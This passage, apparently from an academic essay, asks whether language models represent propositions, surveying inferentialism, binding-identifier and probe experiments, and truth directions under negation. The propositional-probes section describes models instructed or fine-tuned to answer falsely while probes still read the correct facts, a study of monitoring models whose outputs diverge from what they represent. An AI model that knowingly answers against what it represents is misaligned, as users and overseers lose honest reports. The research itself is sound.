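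If coherence is a criterion for belief, logical failure is evidence that a model lacks propositions. Inferentialism goes further and holds that treating some claims as excluding others is part of having propositions at all. This reverses the order that Mácha assumes, so he would first need to show that models can't tell which claims exclude which, without relying on the premise that they lack propositions. Inferentialism could also count against models. If a model's judgements of compatibility broke down under modest changes of subject or wording, an inferentialist couldn't say that it grasped the propositions and merely reasoned badly about them.

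Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that this account fits language models better than one based on truth conditions. They rely on the idea of material inference, which Brandom took from Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars thought that "It's an apple, so it's a fruit" is a good inference as it stands, and that people learn to make it directly. A defender of formal logic would say that it has a hidden premise, that all apples are fruit. Brandom adds that logical words come later and let people state the connections they already rely on when they make inferences, as in "If it's an apple, it's a fruit."

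According to Arai and Tsugawa, models learn in this order. Their designers give them no rules of logic, and they pick up patterns of inference from the way people use words in the training text. This is a plausible account of how models learn, but it doesn't show that a trained model has no formal ability. A model that learned "so it's a fruit" from examples might also have learned from them how "or" works, whatever the sentences are about. The comparison is also incomplete for models trained only on text. Brandom's account includes the circumstances in which perception entitles someone to make a claim, and Arai and Tsugawa concede that text-only models fit only a more extreme version of inferentialism, which leaves perception out.

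Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore raised a difficulty for all theories of this kind. Suppose people generally infer "It's dangerous" from "It's a brown cow". If inferences fix meaning, then being dangerous is part of the meaning of "brown cow", but not of "brown" or "cow". The meaning of the phrase then can't come from the meanings of its words, which makes it hard to explain how anyone understands a new phrase. Fodor and Lepore themselves thought the inference depends on facts about cows, not on meaning.

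Arai and Tsugawa answer with W. V. Quine's argument that no clean line separates truths of meaning from truths of fact. They add that a model learns "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, with nothing to mark which kind of truth each one is. That may be right, but it answers only half of the objection. To judge whether three new statements conflict, a model has to use the words in each statement and their arrangement to work out what it excludes, because the three have probably never appeared together in its training data. Inferentialists need some account of how the model does this, and the natural place to look is inside the model. So inferentialism changes what counts as having a proposition, but it doesn't make research on internal structure unnecessary.

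### The objection that models undertake no commitments

Brandom's account has a social side that may exclude language models. A speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment. Others may ask for reasons, point out what else the speaker is committed to, and object if the assertion conflicts with an earlier one. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that models don't take part in this practice. They act in accordance with the rules of inference without following them, because nothing they produce counts as a commitment they have to answer for. On this view, a chatbot that gives reasons or withdraws a claim is only simulating assertion. It also doesn't usually assert things on someone else's behalf, since in most conversations no identifiable person takes responsibility for what it produces.

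Sambrotta argues in part that training, even with human feedback, teaches models only which words tend to follow which. This comes close to the redescription fallacy, since it infers what a model can do from how it was trained. The point about answerability is stronger. A person who says that Ana is in Rome and turns out to be wrong loses some credibility and has to remember the correction later, whereas a chatbot that withdraws the same claim will often repeat it in the next conversation. Within a single conversation, though, a user can hold the chatbot to what it wrote, and it may withdraw one of two conflicting claims when challenged. Whether this is a minimal form of commitment or only an imitation depends on how much of the human practice Brandom's theory requires.

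Other inferentialists need not require so much. *Brandom and the brutes* argues that the theory has no good reason to restrict contentful thought to those who can give and ask for reasons. If that is right, a system could have contents because of how its states exclude and support one another, without being answerable to anyone. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau uses commitment differently, to consider whether models can be relied on for facts, and assumes that they produce propositions, some of them false or unstable.

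On Brandom's full account, sorting claims correctly into compatible and incompatible sets is necessary but not sufficient for having propositions, though it may be sufficient on the less demanding versions.

Chalmers notes that theories based on use often fail to settle exactly what a state represents, which is why many philosophers combine them with theories based on information. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in everything a model had read. "The cup is left of the dog" would still entail "The dog is right of the cup" and exclude "The cup is right of the dog". The swap would preserve every inference, so inference alone can't determine which word means *left*. This difficulty matters less for judging compatibility, because the same sets of statements would be compatible before and after the swap. A model could therefore answer every question about compatibility correctly even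 if its use of the words didn't settle which one meant *left*.

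## Whether models bind concepts into structured contents

"The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts, but one could be true and the other false. So to represent either proposition, a model must not only activate the concepts *doctor*, *nurse* and *treat* but also bind them, which here means recording who treated whom.

Without that record, it couldn't judge compatibility either. "The doctor never treated the nurse" contradicts the first sentence but is compatible with the second. A system that kept only the concepts would have the same list for both pairs, so it would have to judge them the same way.

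Smolensky showed that a network can bind things to roles by multiplying vectors. Whether models trained on ordinary text do anything similar is an experimental question.

### Reading a situation from activations

An early positive result concerned BART and T5, two transformers that are small by today's standards. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave the models descriptions of someone draining, pouring or mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and passages from a text adventure with rooms, chests and keys. They trained a linear probe to label propositions, such as "the chest contains the key", as true, false or left open by the text.

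For T5, the probe got the whole situation right in 54 per cent of the adventure texts and 14 per cent of the beaker texts. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start would have been right in 10 and 0 per cent, respectively. The probe got 76 per cent of individual beakers right, compared with 63 per cent under the same assumption.

The intervention by Li and colleagues is more impressive. One text described emptying the first beaker, and another described emptying the second. They replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker with those from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but after the swap 75 per cent of the instructions that T5 wrote were consistent with both being empty. Without the swap, the figures were 38 per cent for the first text and 29 per cent for the second. The activations for a beaker therefore seem to encode a claim about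 that particular beaker.

BART and T5 process the whole input before they produce any output, so their activations at the first mention of a beaker can reflect what happens to it later. This isn't possible in most current models, which process text from left to right.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding in models of the left-to-right kind. A typical passage says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and then asks which city Bob lives in. Their hypothesis was that the model adds one tag to the activations for Alice and France and another to those for Bob and Thailand, then answers by finding the country whose tag matches the person's. They call these tags binding identifiers:

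activation at the k-th person = content of the name + person tag k

activation at the k-th country = content of the country + country tag k

They first replaced the activation at "France" with the activation at the first country in a different passage. The model's answer about Alice changed to match the new country, and its answer about Bob stayed the same.

To test the tags themselves, they averaged over many passages, so that the contents of particular names cancelled out and only the difference between tag 1 and tag 2 remained. They then used this difference to swap the tags on the two countries in LLaMA 30B. Accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less, as expected if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the people had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Changes of the same size in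 random directions had almost no effect.

The tags aren't specific to one topic. In passages about three people and their countries, tags taken from passages about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the original kind of tag and about a third by chance. Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large model from two families, although models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

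Adding vectors for John and Mary lost who loves whom, but addition works here because a transformer keeps a separate activation for each token. If the model added all four activations into one list, the tags would be useless, since

(Alice + person tag 1) + (France + country tag 1) + (Bob + person tag 2) + (Thailand + country tag 2)

comes to the same total if the two countries exchange tags. Smolensky's multiplication fits a whole structure into one list of numbers. A transformer can leave the parts where they are and use attention to match them, which is simpler and still gives a form of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, because the same vector for Alice can go with either tag.

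### Propositional probes

Once researchers can read the tags, they can try to reconstruct whole statements. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this with Tulu 2, a model with 13 billion parameters. Each text gave two people a country, a job and a favourite food, which makes six propositions, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). The method has three steps:

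1. Four simple probes go through the activations and pick out names, countries, jobs and foods.
2. For each country, job or food, a program calculates how well its tag matches the tag on each name.
3. The program pairs the item with the best-matching name and outputs the proposition.

Step 2 depends on knowing which part of the activation holds the tag. Feng and colleagues moved the two people's tags to their midpoint and did the same with the countries' tags, which reduced the model to chance between the two answers. They then looked for pairs of directions, one for the person and one for the country, that restored the right answer when used together, and found that 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough.

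They trained the probes on template sentences and tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they also asked the model directly about each person. They then repeated both tests with an extra instruction at the start of the text, "Always answer the opposite." The table gives the percentage of texts for which all six propositions were right:

| Text | Probe | Asking the model | Probe, with the instruction | Asking, with the instruction |
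|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97 | 100 | 98 | 7 |
| Short stories | 55 | 93 | 55 | 4 |
| Spanish | 26 | 40 | 24 | 6 |

Getting all six right is a hard test, and the probe usually recovered most of them. The last two columns matter most. The probe's readings stayed almost the same while the model's answers went wrong, even though the instruction came first and could have changed every later activation. The activations therefore carry what the text says about Carol, not just a disposition to give a certain answer, and the model can use that information to answer correctly or incorrectly.

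In another test, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about the Spanish texts. None of its answers were then correct, but the probe's overlap with the correct propositions fell only from 0.78 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

Stereotypes gave a different result. Both the answers and the probe did worse when a text made clear that someone in a stereotypically male job was a woman than when the text fitted the stereotype, though the probe was much less affected. So the bias seems to enter partly when the model binds the gender to the job. If so, the model sometimes misrepresents what the text says, which meets one of the requirements for having representations at all.

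Researchers had to list the possible names, countries, jobs and foods in advance, and the matching was already unreliable with three people. The tags also largely follow order of mention, which is a problem in longer texts. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, retrieval by order works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but badly for those in the middle. The models also use two other mechanisms, one based on the word an item goes with and one that points directly to the item.

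### A grid of entities and relations

One tag per person isn't enough when a text gives several facts about each. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, both cities go with Jose, and the model has to keep them apart. In April 2026, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, reported that two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, do this with something like a grid. One of their texts introduces Sean, who comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and then Jose:

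| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Each city has two indices, one for the person and one for the relation, both numbered in order of introduction. Berlin is in cell (2, 2). The researchers applied a form of regression to the activation at each city to find the few directions that best predict the two indices. Two to five directions gave an almost perfect fit. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20, and the main experiments used layer 15. The activations formed a grid when plotted along the two best directions, with one direction separating the people and the other the relations.

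To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues needed a question that a model couldn't answer by copying. The prompt "Jose is now living in" nearly repeats a phrase from the text, so a model could find that phrase and copy the next word. They instead used an analogy, in effect "Sean goes with Perm, so what does Jose go with?", which requires the model to work out the relation from the example.

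In one experiment, the researchers moved the activation at a city such as "Berlin" to thousands of points across the plane of the grid and recorded the score the model gave that city as the answer. The score was highest when the activation was in the city's own cell and fell smoothly as it moved away. In another experiment, accuracy dropped sharply when they pushed the cities' activations along the grid directions, while pushing them along random directions had little or no effect.

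They could also move the answer from one cell towards another. Suppose the example pairs Sean with Phoenix, so that the right answer for Jose is Austin. Shifting the activation at "Phoenix" in the question from relation 1 to relation 2 should lower the score for "Austin" and raise the score for "Berlin". Shifts of this kind consistently had the predicted effect. Shifting the entity index of the name in the question also worked as predicted, moving the answer towards the next person's row, as did shifting either index at the last token. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model takes the relation index from the example and the entity index from the name, combines them at the last token and retrieves the word in that cell.

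The second index tracks the relation to some extent, and not only the order of the words. To test whether "relation 2" just means "the second city mentioned after a name", the researchers left the first person's facts in order and shuffled those of the later people. The grid kept its shape, and a reading method learned from shuffled texts still worked fairly well on the originals, with a fit of about 0.8 where 1 is perfect. In 13 other arrangements, including some in which people lacked certain relations, the fit stayed around 0.95. Similar relations also produced similar positions, with the jobs a person disliked close together and away from the jobs the person merely held.

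The evidence that different subjects share one grid is weaker. A reading method learned from texts about one subject often failed on texts about another. Adding a correction to the activations improved the results, but the formula calculates that correction separately for each cell. The correction already contains information about which cell is which, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

Most of the texts were machine-generated. In a collection of real documents, the researchers found signs of the grid only where passages resembled the texts they had trained on. They also don't explain how a model assigns the indices, or what happens when something changes role, such as when a city in one sentence becomes the subject of the next.

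### The part that a model can put into words

The binding studies looked for structure anywhere in the activations. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, November 2026) looked in a much smaller part of them, called J-space, which accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of their variation. J-space, named in earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, is built from one direction in activation space for each token in the vocabulary. Each direction on average makes the model more likely to produce its token. The J-space part of an activation can be written as a short list of words, so it is roughly the part that the model can put into words.

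Dawlah and colleagues wanted to know whether J-space records who did what. Their sentences used pairs such as doctor and nurse, and varied each person's role and place in the sentence separately, as in "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The doctor was treated by the nurse". A probe therefore couldn't succeed just by checking who came first. These are the percentages of roles that the probes got right from the activation at the end of the sentence, where guessing would give 50:

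| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Everything outside J-space | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random subspace of equal size | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| J-space | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

The random subspace controls for size. Each J-space reading used at most 16 directions, while the full activation has thousands, so a probe might do badly on J-space because it has fewer directions to use. But 16 directions chosen at random did slightly better than J-space in all three models. Almost all the role information is outside J-space. More flexible probes didn't change this.

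The near-perfect figures come from probes trained and tested on the same pair of people. Probes tested on a new pair scored below chance when they used the full activation at the end of the sentence, which the researchers attribute to the set-up. They scored about 60 to 64 per cent when they used the full activation at the token for the person. The models clearly record the role, but the study gives only modest evidence that they record "the one who did it" in the same way for everyone.

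The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions during a run. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the person's token cut accuracy on who did what from 99 to 74 per cent, while accuracy on a comparison question about the people's professions stayed at 92 per cent. Removing ten random directions barely affected binding. Of the three models, only Gemma-3-27B-IT showed this effect, and it held for three versions of the method. J-space can therefore matter for binding even where a probe can hardly read roles from it. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only one of the three with post-training, which might explain the difference, but it was also larger than the other Gemma model.

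Qwen3.6-27B showed no such damage. The Gemma-3-12B result is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. The model's accuracy on roles fell from 88 to 74 per cent, but it also got worse at the comparison question, so the test could not isolate binding. In a further experiment, pushing activations along a "role" direction affected binding no more than control pushes did, but the editing method failed a separate check of its strength in all three models, so this result is weak evidence.

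The decoding result is the important evidence about representation. It shows that the activation contains information about how *doctor*, *nurse* and *treat* combine into a proposition, in a part that doesn't translate directly into words. Someone who inspected only the words in J-space would miss this information and might conclude that the model had only an unstructured set of concepts.

### Facts and rules gathered for a question

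People who follow a story usually keep track of how things stand, but language models may work differently. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models texts that listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and ended with "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama 13B, probes on the final token correctly identified whether an object was in the box in question nearly 90 per cent of the time, where chance was about 50. When probes were used to identify which box each mentioned object was in, they were right less than 30 per cent of the time, where chance was about 12.

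So the model gathers what it needs about a box once the text names that box, and doesn't seem to maintain an up-to-date inventory. This method can go wrong because the model handles removal with a tag that suppresses the removed object in every box, not just the one it was taken from. If someone takes a jar from Box 2 while another jar stays in Box 5, for example, the tag could hide both. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of error from the tag, confirmed them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

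The same delay shows up when models apply rules. *A Implies B* (2024) examines three models with up to 27 billion parameters on small logic problems. A typical problem has two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true. The model has to give the truth value of C. The models had seen examples of short proofs, so a good answer begins "A is true".

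The study traces how a model arrives at that first "A". Four groups of attention heads do most of the work, and they become active mainly after the question appears:

1. Rule-locating heads find the rule that ends in C.
2. Mover heads carry information about that rule to the position where the answer will begin.
3. Fact-processing heads give most of their weight to the relevant fact.
4. Decision heads select the letter A, which the model then writes.

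To test whether these heads were enough, the researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on the question about C but fixed all the other heads at the values they would have had for a question about E. With only 13 heads working normally, the model's preference for the right letter was 94 per cent as strong as usual. When they fixed any one of the four groups as well, the preference fell to 17 per cent or reversed.

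This is evidence that a model can treat a rule as a structured whole, matching its conclusion to a question and checking its conditions against facts. In Gemma-2-27B, other heads respond to whether the rule contains "and" or "or" and affect the answer accordingly. However, the circuit covers only the first word of a very short proof. The models got 14 to 30 per cent of the problems wrong, and current reasoning models are far more capable. The problems also used single letters, so the heads might rely on symbol matching that wouldn't carry over to ordinary sentences.

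Gathering facts on demand works well when the question specifies which facts are relevant, as in "What is in Box 1?" or "Is C true?" It works less well for judging compatibility, since "Can these statements all be true?" doesn't name a box or rule. The model has to work out which statements bear on one another. Writing out intermediate steps should help, because each step can raise a narrower question.

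### Do these bindings amount to propositions?

An index such as "entity 2, relation 2" picks out Jose's home in one text and might pick out the place where someone designed a brush in another. This isn't a serious objection to the view that models bind concepts into structured contents. A railway timetable can be right or wrong about when a train leaves, even though its row and column numbers mean nothing outside it. What the indices connect does carry over from one text to another, since the activation at "Berlin" contains information about Berlin wherever the word appears.

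On the structured account, representing "Jose lives in Berlin" requires something for Jose, for living in a place and for Berlin, and something that links them. Researchers have found such states in models, and when they changed only the link, the model's answer changed as predicted. Feng and Steinhardt also replaced what the model represented about Alice without changing what it represented about Bob. This comes close to meeting Mácha's second condition, that we can locate a proposition and change it independently of others. His premise that models represent meaning only at the level of tokens looks false for simple statements in a short text.

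But a proposition involves more than binding. "Jose lives in Berlin", "Jose doesn't live in Berlin" and "Does Jose live in Berlin?" all connect the same person with the same city, so a model must also record which of these the text says. Li and colleagues' probe separated true from false and unknown, but in small artificial worlds. Whether larger models have a general truth direction is a separate question.

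The bindings in these experiments are also very simple, like entries in a table with one value for each person and relation. None of the binding studies tested sentences like "Ana is in Paris or Rome", which doesn't give a single value, or "Carol thinks that Greg lives in Italy", which puts one proposition inside another.

These experiments also didn't test contradictions. The texts gave each person one country, or each person and relation one city, so we don't know what happens when one sentence says Jose lives in Berlin and another says he lives in Austin. If the model bound both cities to the same person and relation, the conflict might be easier to detect. But the model would also have to use information about the relation, because a person can like two foods but can't live wholly in two cities.

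### From short texts to stored knowledge

None of this shows that models store their general knowledge in the same form. A model can index each person in a short text by order of mention, but Namibia has no fixed position across trillions of words of training data. Feng and Steinhardt distinguish binding in activations from recalling facts stored in weights, and Li and colleagues studied only new situations, leaving background knowledge aside.

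Stored facts may be less well structured than those a model represents while processing a text. Models that learn "A is B" often fail on "B is A", whereas Li and colleagues could partly read the relation between a key and a chest from the activation at either word. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and methods differ, but it is consistent with the editing experiments, in which changing one stored fact often disturbed others.

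A model can still use the two forms together. To say which city Bob lives in, LLaMA had to get Thailand from the passage and Bangkok from its weights. A model can therefore use a stored fact to work out something a new statement implies, even if it stores that fact in a form researchers can't cleanly separate from the rest.

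## Whether models track truth through negation, conjunction and disjunction

"Jose lives in Berlin" and "Jose doesn't live in Berlin" link the same man to the same city, but exactly one of them is true, so a state that represents truth has to do more than bind the man to the city. It should indicate the opposite truth value when "not" is added. For two claims joined by "and" (a conjunction), it should indicate truth only when both are true, and for two joined by "or" (a disjunction), when at least one is. The three statements about Ana conflict only because of how they apply "or" and "not" to "Ana is in Paris" and "Ana is in Rome", so a model that didn't track truth through these words couldn't reliably detect the conflict.

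### How a truth direction is found

In the simplest method, researchers label statements as true or false and record the model's activation at the end of each one. The truth direction is the average activation for the true statements minus the average for the false ones. To score a new statement, researchers multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in the truth direction and add up the products, counting the statement as true if the total is positive.

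Suppose that activations had only two numbers, with these invented values:

| Statement | Activation | Score with direction (1, 2) | Score with direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first number in each activation records whether the statement is true. The second records whether the city and the country belong together, and "not" has no effect on it. Researchers who use only the two statements without "not" get

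(1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4)

which points the same way as (1, 2). This direction sorts those two statements perfectly and gets both negated statements backwards. If the researchers use all four statements, the second numbers cancel out, and the resulting direction, (1, 0), gets everything right.

Probes usually turn a score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The direction (1, 2) gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.99 and its negation 0.95, which add up to more than 1. The direction (1, 0) gives them 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to 1.

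Some researchers use this constraint to find a probe without any labels. As *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains, they look for the probe that minimises

(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

where q and q′ are its probabilities for a statement and its negation. The first term penalises incoherence, and the other penalises sitting on the fence. With 0.99 and 0.95 the first term is 0.88, and with 0.73 and 0.27 it is zero. But it would also be zero for a probe that detected only the word "not", giving 0.9 to every statement without it and 0.1 to every statement with it. This is one reason why coherence alone isn't enough, as Herrmann and Levinstein argue.

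### Why early probes failed on "not"

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) review this research in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark then presented evidence of a linear structure, in which one direction separates true statements from false ones across several topics and sentence forms. To fix the failure on negation, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed using two directions, a general truth direction and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), their classifier told truths from lies with 94 per cent accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

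Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. A direction found from statements without "not" scored 0.981 on other such statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction found from both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

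There are at least three explanations for the reversal. Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blamed the models, because the same simple probes did better on more capable ones. They trained probes on statements without "not" about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions:

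| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and post-trained versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, post-trained version | 6 |

Passing required only an AUROC above 0.5, so some of these successes may be weak. But the probes were the same throughout, so the trend is hard to attribute to them.

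Poulis and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10 but did well on them by the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and after that the general direction accounted for the larger share. The two-dimensional structure seems to be an intermediate stage in the model's computation. Bao and colleagues also read their 8B models at layers 12 and 13, so some of the failures they attribute to the models may be due more to the choice of layer.

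If that is right, the early reversal isn't really a failure. A system that first works out whether Paris is in France and then applies "not" should pass through a stage where its state records only whether the city and country match, as the early layers appear to do.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth directions in the early and middle layers were almost at right angles to those for the bare statements. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore not work when someone asks the model a question.

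### "And" and "or"

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of probe did better than chance on both. Scores were notably higher for "and" than for "or" on three topics (animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations). More capable models generally did better.

These results show less than they seem to, because of how the scoring works:

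| First part | Second part | Number of true parts | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 2 | true | true |
| true | false | 1 | false | true |
| false | true | 1 | false | true |
| false | false | 0 | false | false |

A direction that only counted a statement's true parts would have a perfect AUROC of 1 on conjunctions and on disjunctions, even though it didn't distinguish "and" from "or". True conjunctions have two true parts and false ones have one or none, while true disjunctions have one or two and false ones have none. Bao and colleagues tested the two sets separately, so their scores don't rule this out. A better test would mix the sets and look at statements with exactly one true part, which are false with "and" and true with "or". Negation is a harder test, because a direction that ignored "not" would score close to 0.

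A count of true parts isn't enough to judge a statement like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which is false if the count is too low or too high. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on lists of two cities, where "exactly 2" means "both". Its accuracy began to drop with lists of three, and it scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained directly on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contain some of the information, but along a different direction. Sums with two or three operations gave similar results.

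The models in this study had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the probes read their activations before the models generated any text. The results therefore indicate what small models can compute in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

### Truth that doesn't reach the answer

A model could represent the truth of a negated statement and still answer wrongly. In November 2026, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with answers for six base models and their post-trained versions. The test used 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. The measure is sensitivity,

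d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

where z converts a probability into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Chance gives 0, a reversed ordering gives a negative number, and 4.54 is the maximum for this many pairs.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 4.54 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
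| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 4.34 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.31 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes reached the maximum score in every base model, but the answers of base OLMo 2 tracked truth only weakly, and base Apertus tended to favour "True" more for false statements than for true ones. Both models answered "False" to almost everything, so their answer scores reflect how strongly they leaned towards "True" for each statement. Post-training fixed the answers wherever the base model had done badly. The answer scores for the two base Gemma models are less reliable because those models rarely gave either permitted answer.

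The perfect probe scores don't establish Laubrock's conclusion that the base models had combined each fact with the negation and that some then misread the result. Every statement in the set contained "not", so a probe could learn to detect whether the city and country belong together and then reverse the result. In the invented example, the two negated statements alone give the direction (1, −2), which would sort them correctly even if the first number, the one for truth, were missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point that researchers can tell what a probe measures only from cases where the candidate explanations predict different results.

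Laubrock ran a test of that kind, training a probe on statements without "not" and applying it to negated ones. Its sensitivity on the negated statements was −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model imitates example conversations, the same kind of probe reached +0.69 and +3.05. The direction that separates simple truths from falsehoods apparently tracked whether the city and country matched before fine-tuning and whether the statement was true afterwards, clearly in Apertus and weakly in OLMo 2. So post-training seems to have changed both what these models represented at the point where they prepare an answer and how they used it.

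Interventions indicate that fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 encodes the negated statement itself. Replacing the base model's activations for the statement at layer 12 with those of the fine-tuned model transferred 82 per cent of the improvement, even though the rest of the network was unchanged. In Apertus, the same replacement transferred at most 23 per cent, and most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement.

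The training data may explain the repair. OLMo 2's example conversations included 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true or false. Laubrock found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and on that task post-training made the models' answers worse on average.

### Two accounts of how "not" works

Asher and Bhar suspected that models treat "not" as just another token instead of applying it to the content of a sentence. Two studies from 2026 looked for the mechanism and reached different conclusions about what matters most.

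Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model might *suppress* amphibians after starting from animals in general, or it might *construct* a representation of "not an amphibian" that favours mammals and other alternatives. They found both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with construction more prominent. Attention carries "not" to the position of "amphibian", and in the middle layers it carries a combined representation to the end of the prompt. The contribution of these layers favoured words that fit the negated phrase for more than 80 per cent of the prompts.

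The six models preferred the right word on only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated prompts, but adding "not" moved their preferences in the right direction at least 95 per cent of the time. Attention in later layers partly caused these errors by promoting words that were merely associated, such as "frog" with "amphibian". Disabling that attention raised Llama-3.1's accuracy from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent.

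Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, place more emphasis on suppression of the original answer. They asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which models often wrongly answer with "Madrid". In Gemma 3 12B, "not" shifted the activation at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question, and subtracting this shift brought back the original answer in up to 49 per cent of cases. In later layers, attention heads that would have retrieved "Madrid" became weaker, others strengthened the idea that the answer is a city, and certain units promoted a preferred alternative, such as "Paris". When the model is very confident of the original answer, the suppression is too weak to overcome it.

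Construction is closer to what logic requires, since the model forms a meaning for the negated phrase and works from that. With suppression, knowing the answer well makes the negated question harder, though it should make it easier for someone who understands "not". But both studies asked models to supply a word, and a model can choose "Paris" without registering that "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is false. Probes on whole statements give more direct evidence of whether models register that.

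### Coherence and stability

If a truth direction handles "not", "and" and "or" correctly, its readings for different claims should be consistent with each other. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief, using probes on whole activations and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour, and training a probe on varied data gave a direction that worked across subjects. The models did least well on coherence, the criterion that matters most for judging compatibility, where their results were only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard still think that models can have attitudes to propositions on some functionalist accounts of belief, which define a belief by what it does.

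In September 2026, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to measure how well one belief survives alongside the others. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a belief A as

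γ(A) = (number of claims x for which P(A | x) > t) / (number of claims x)

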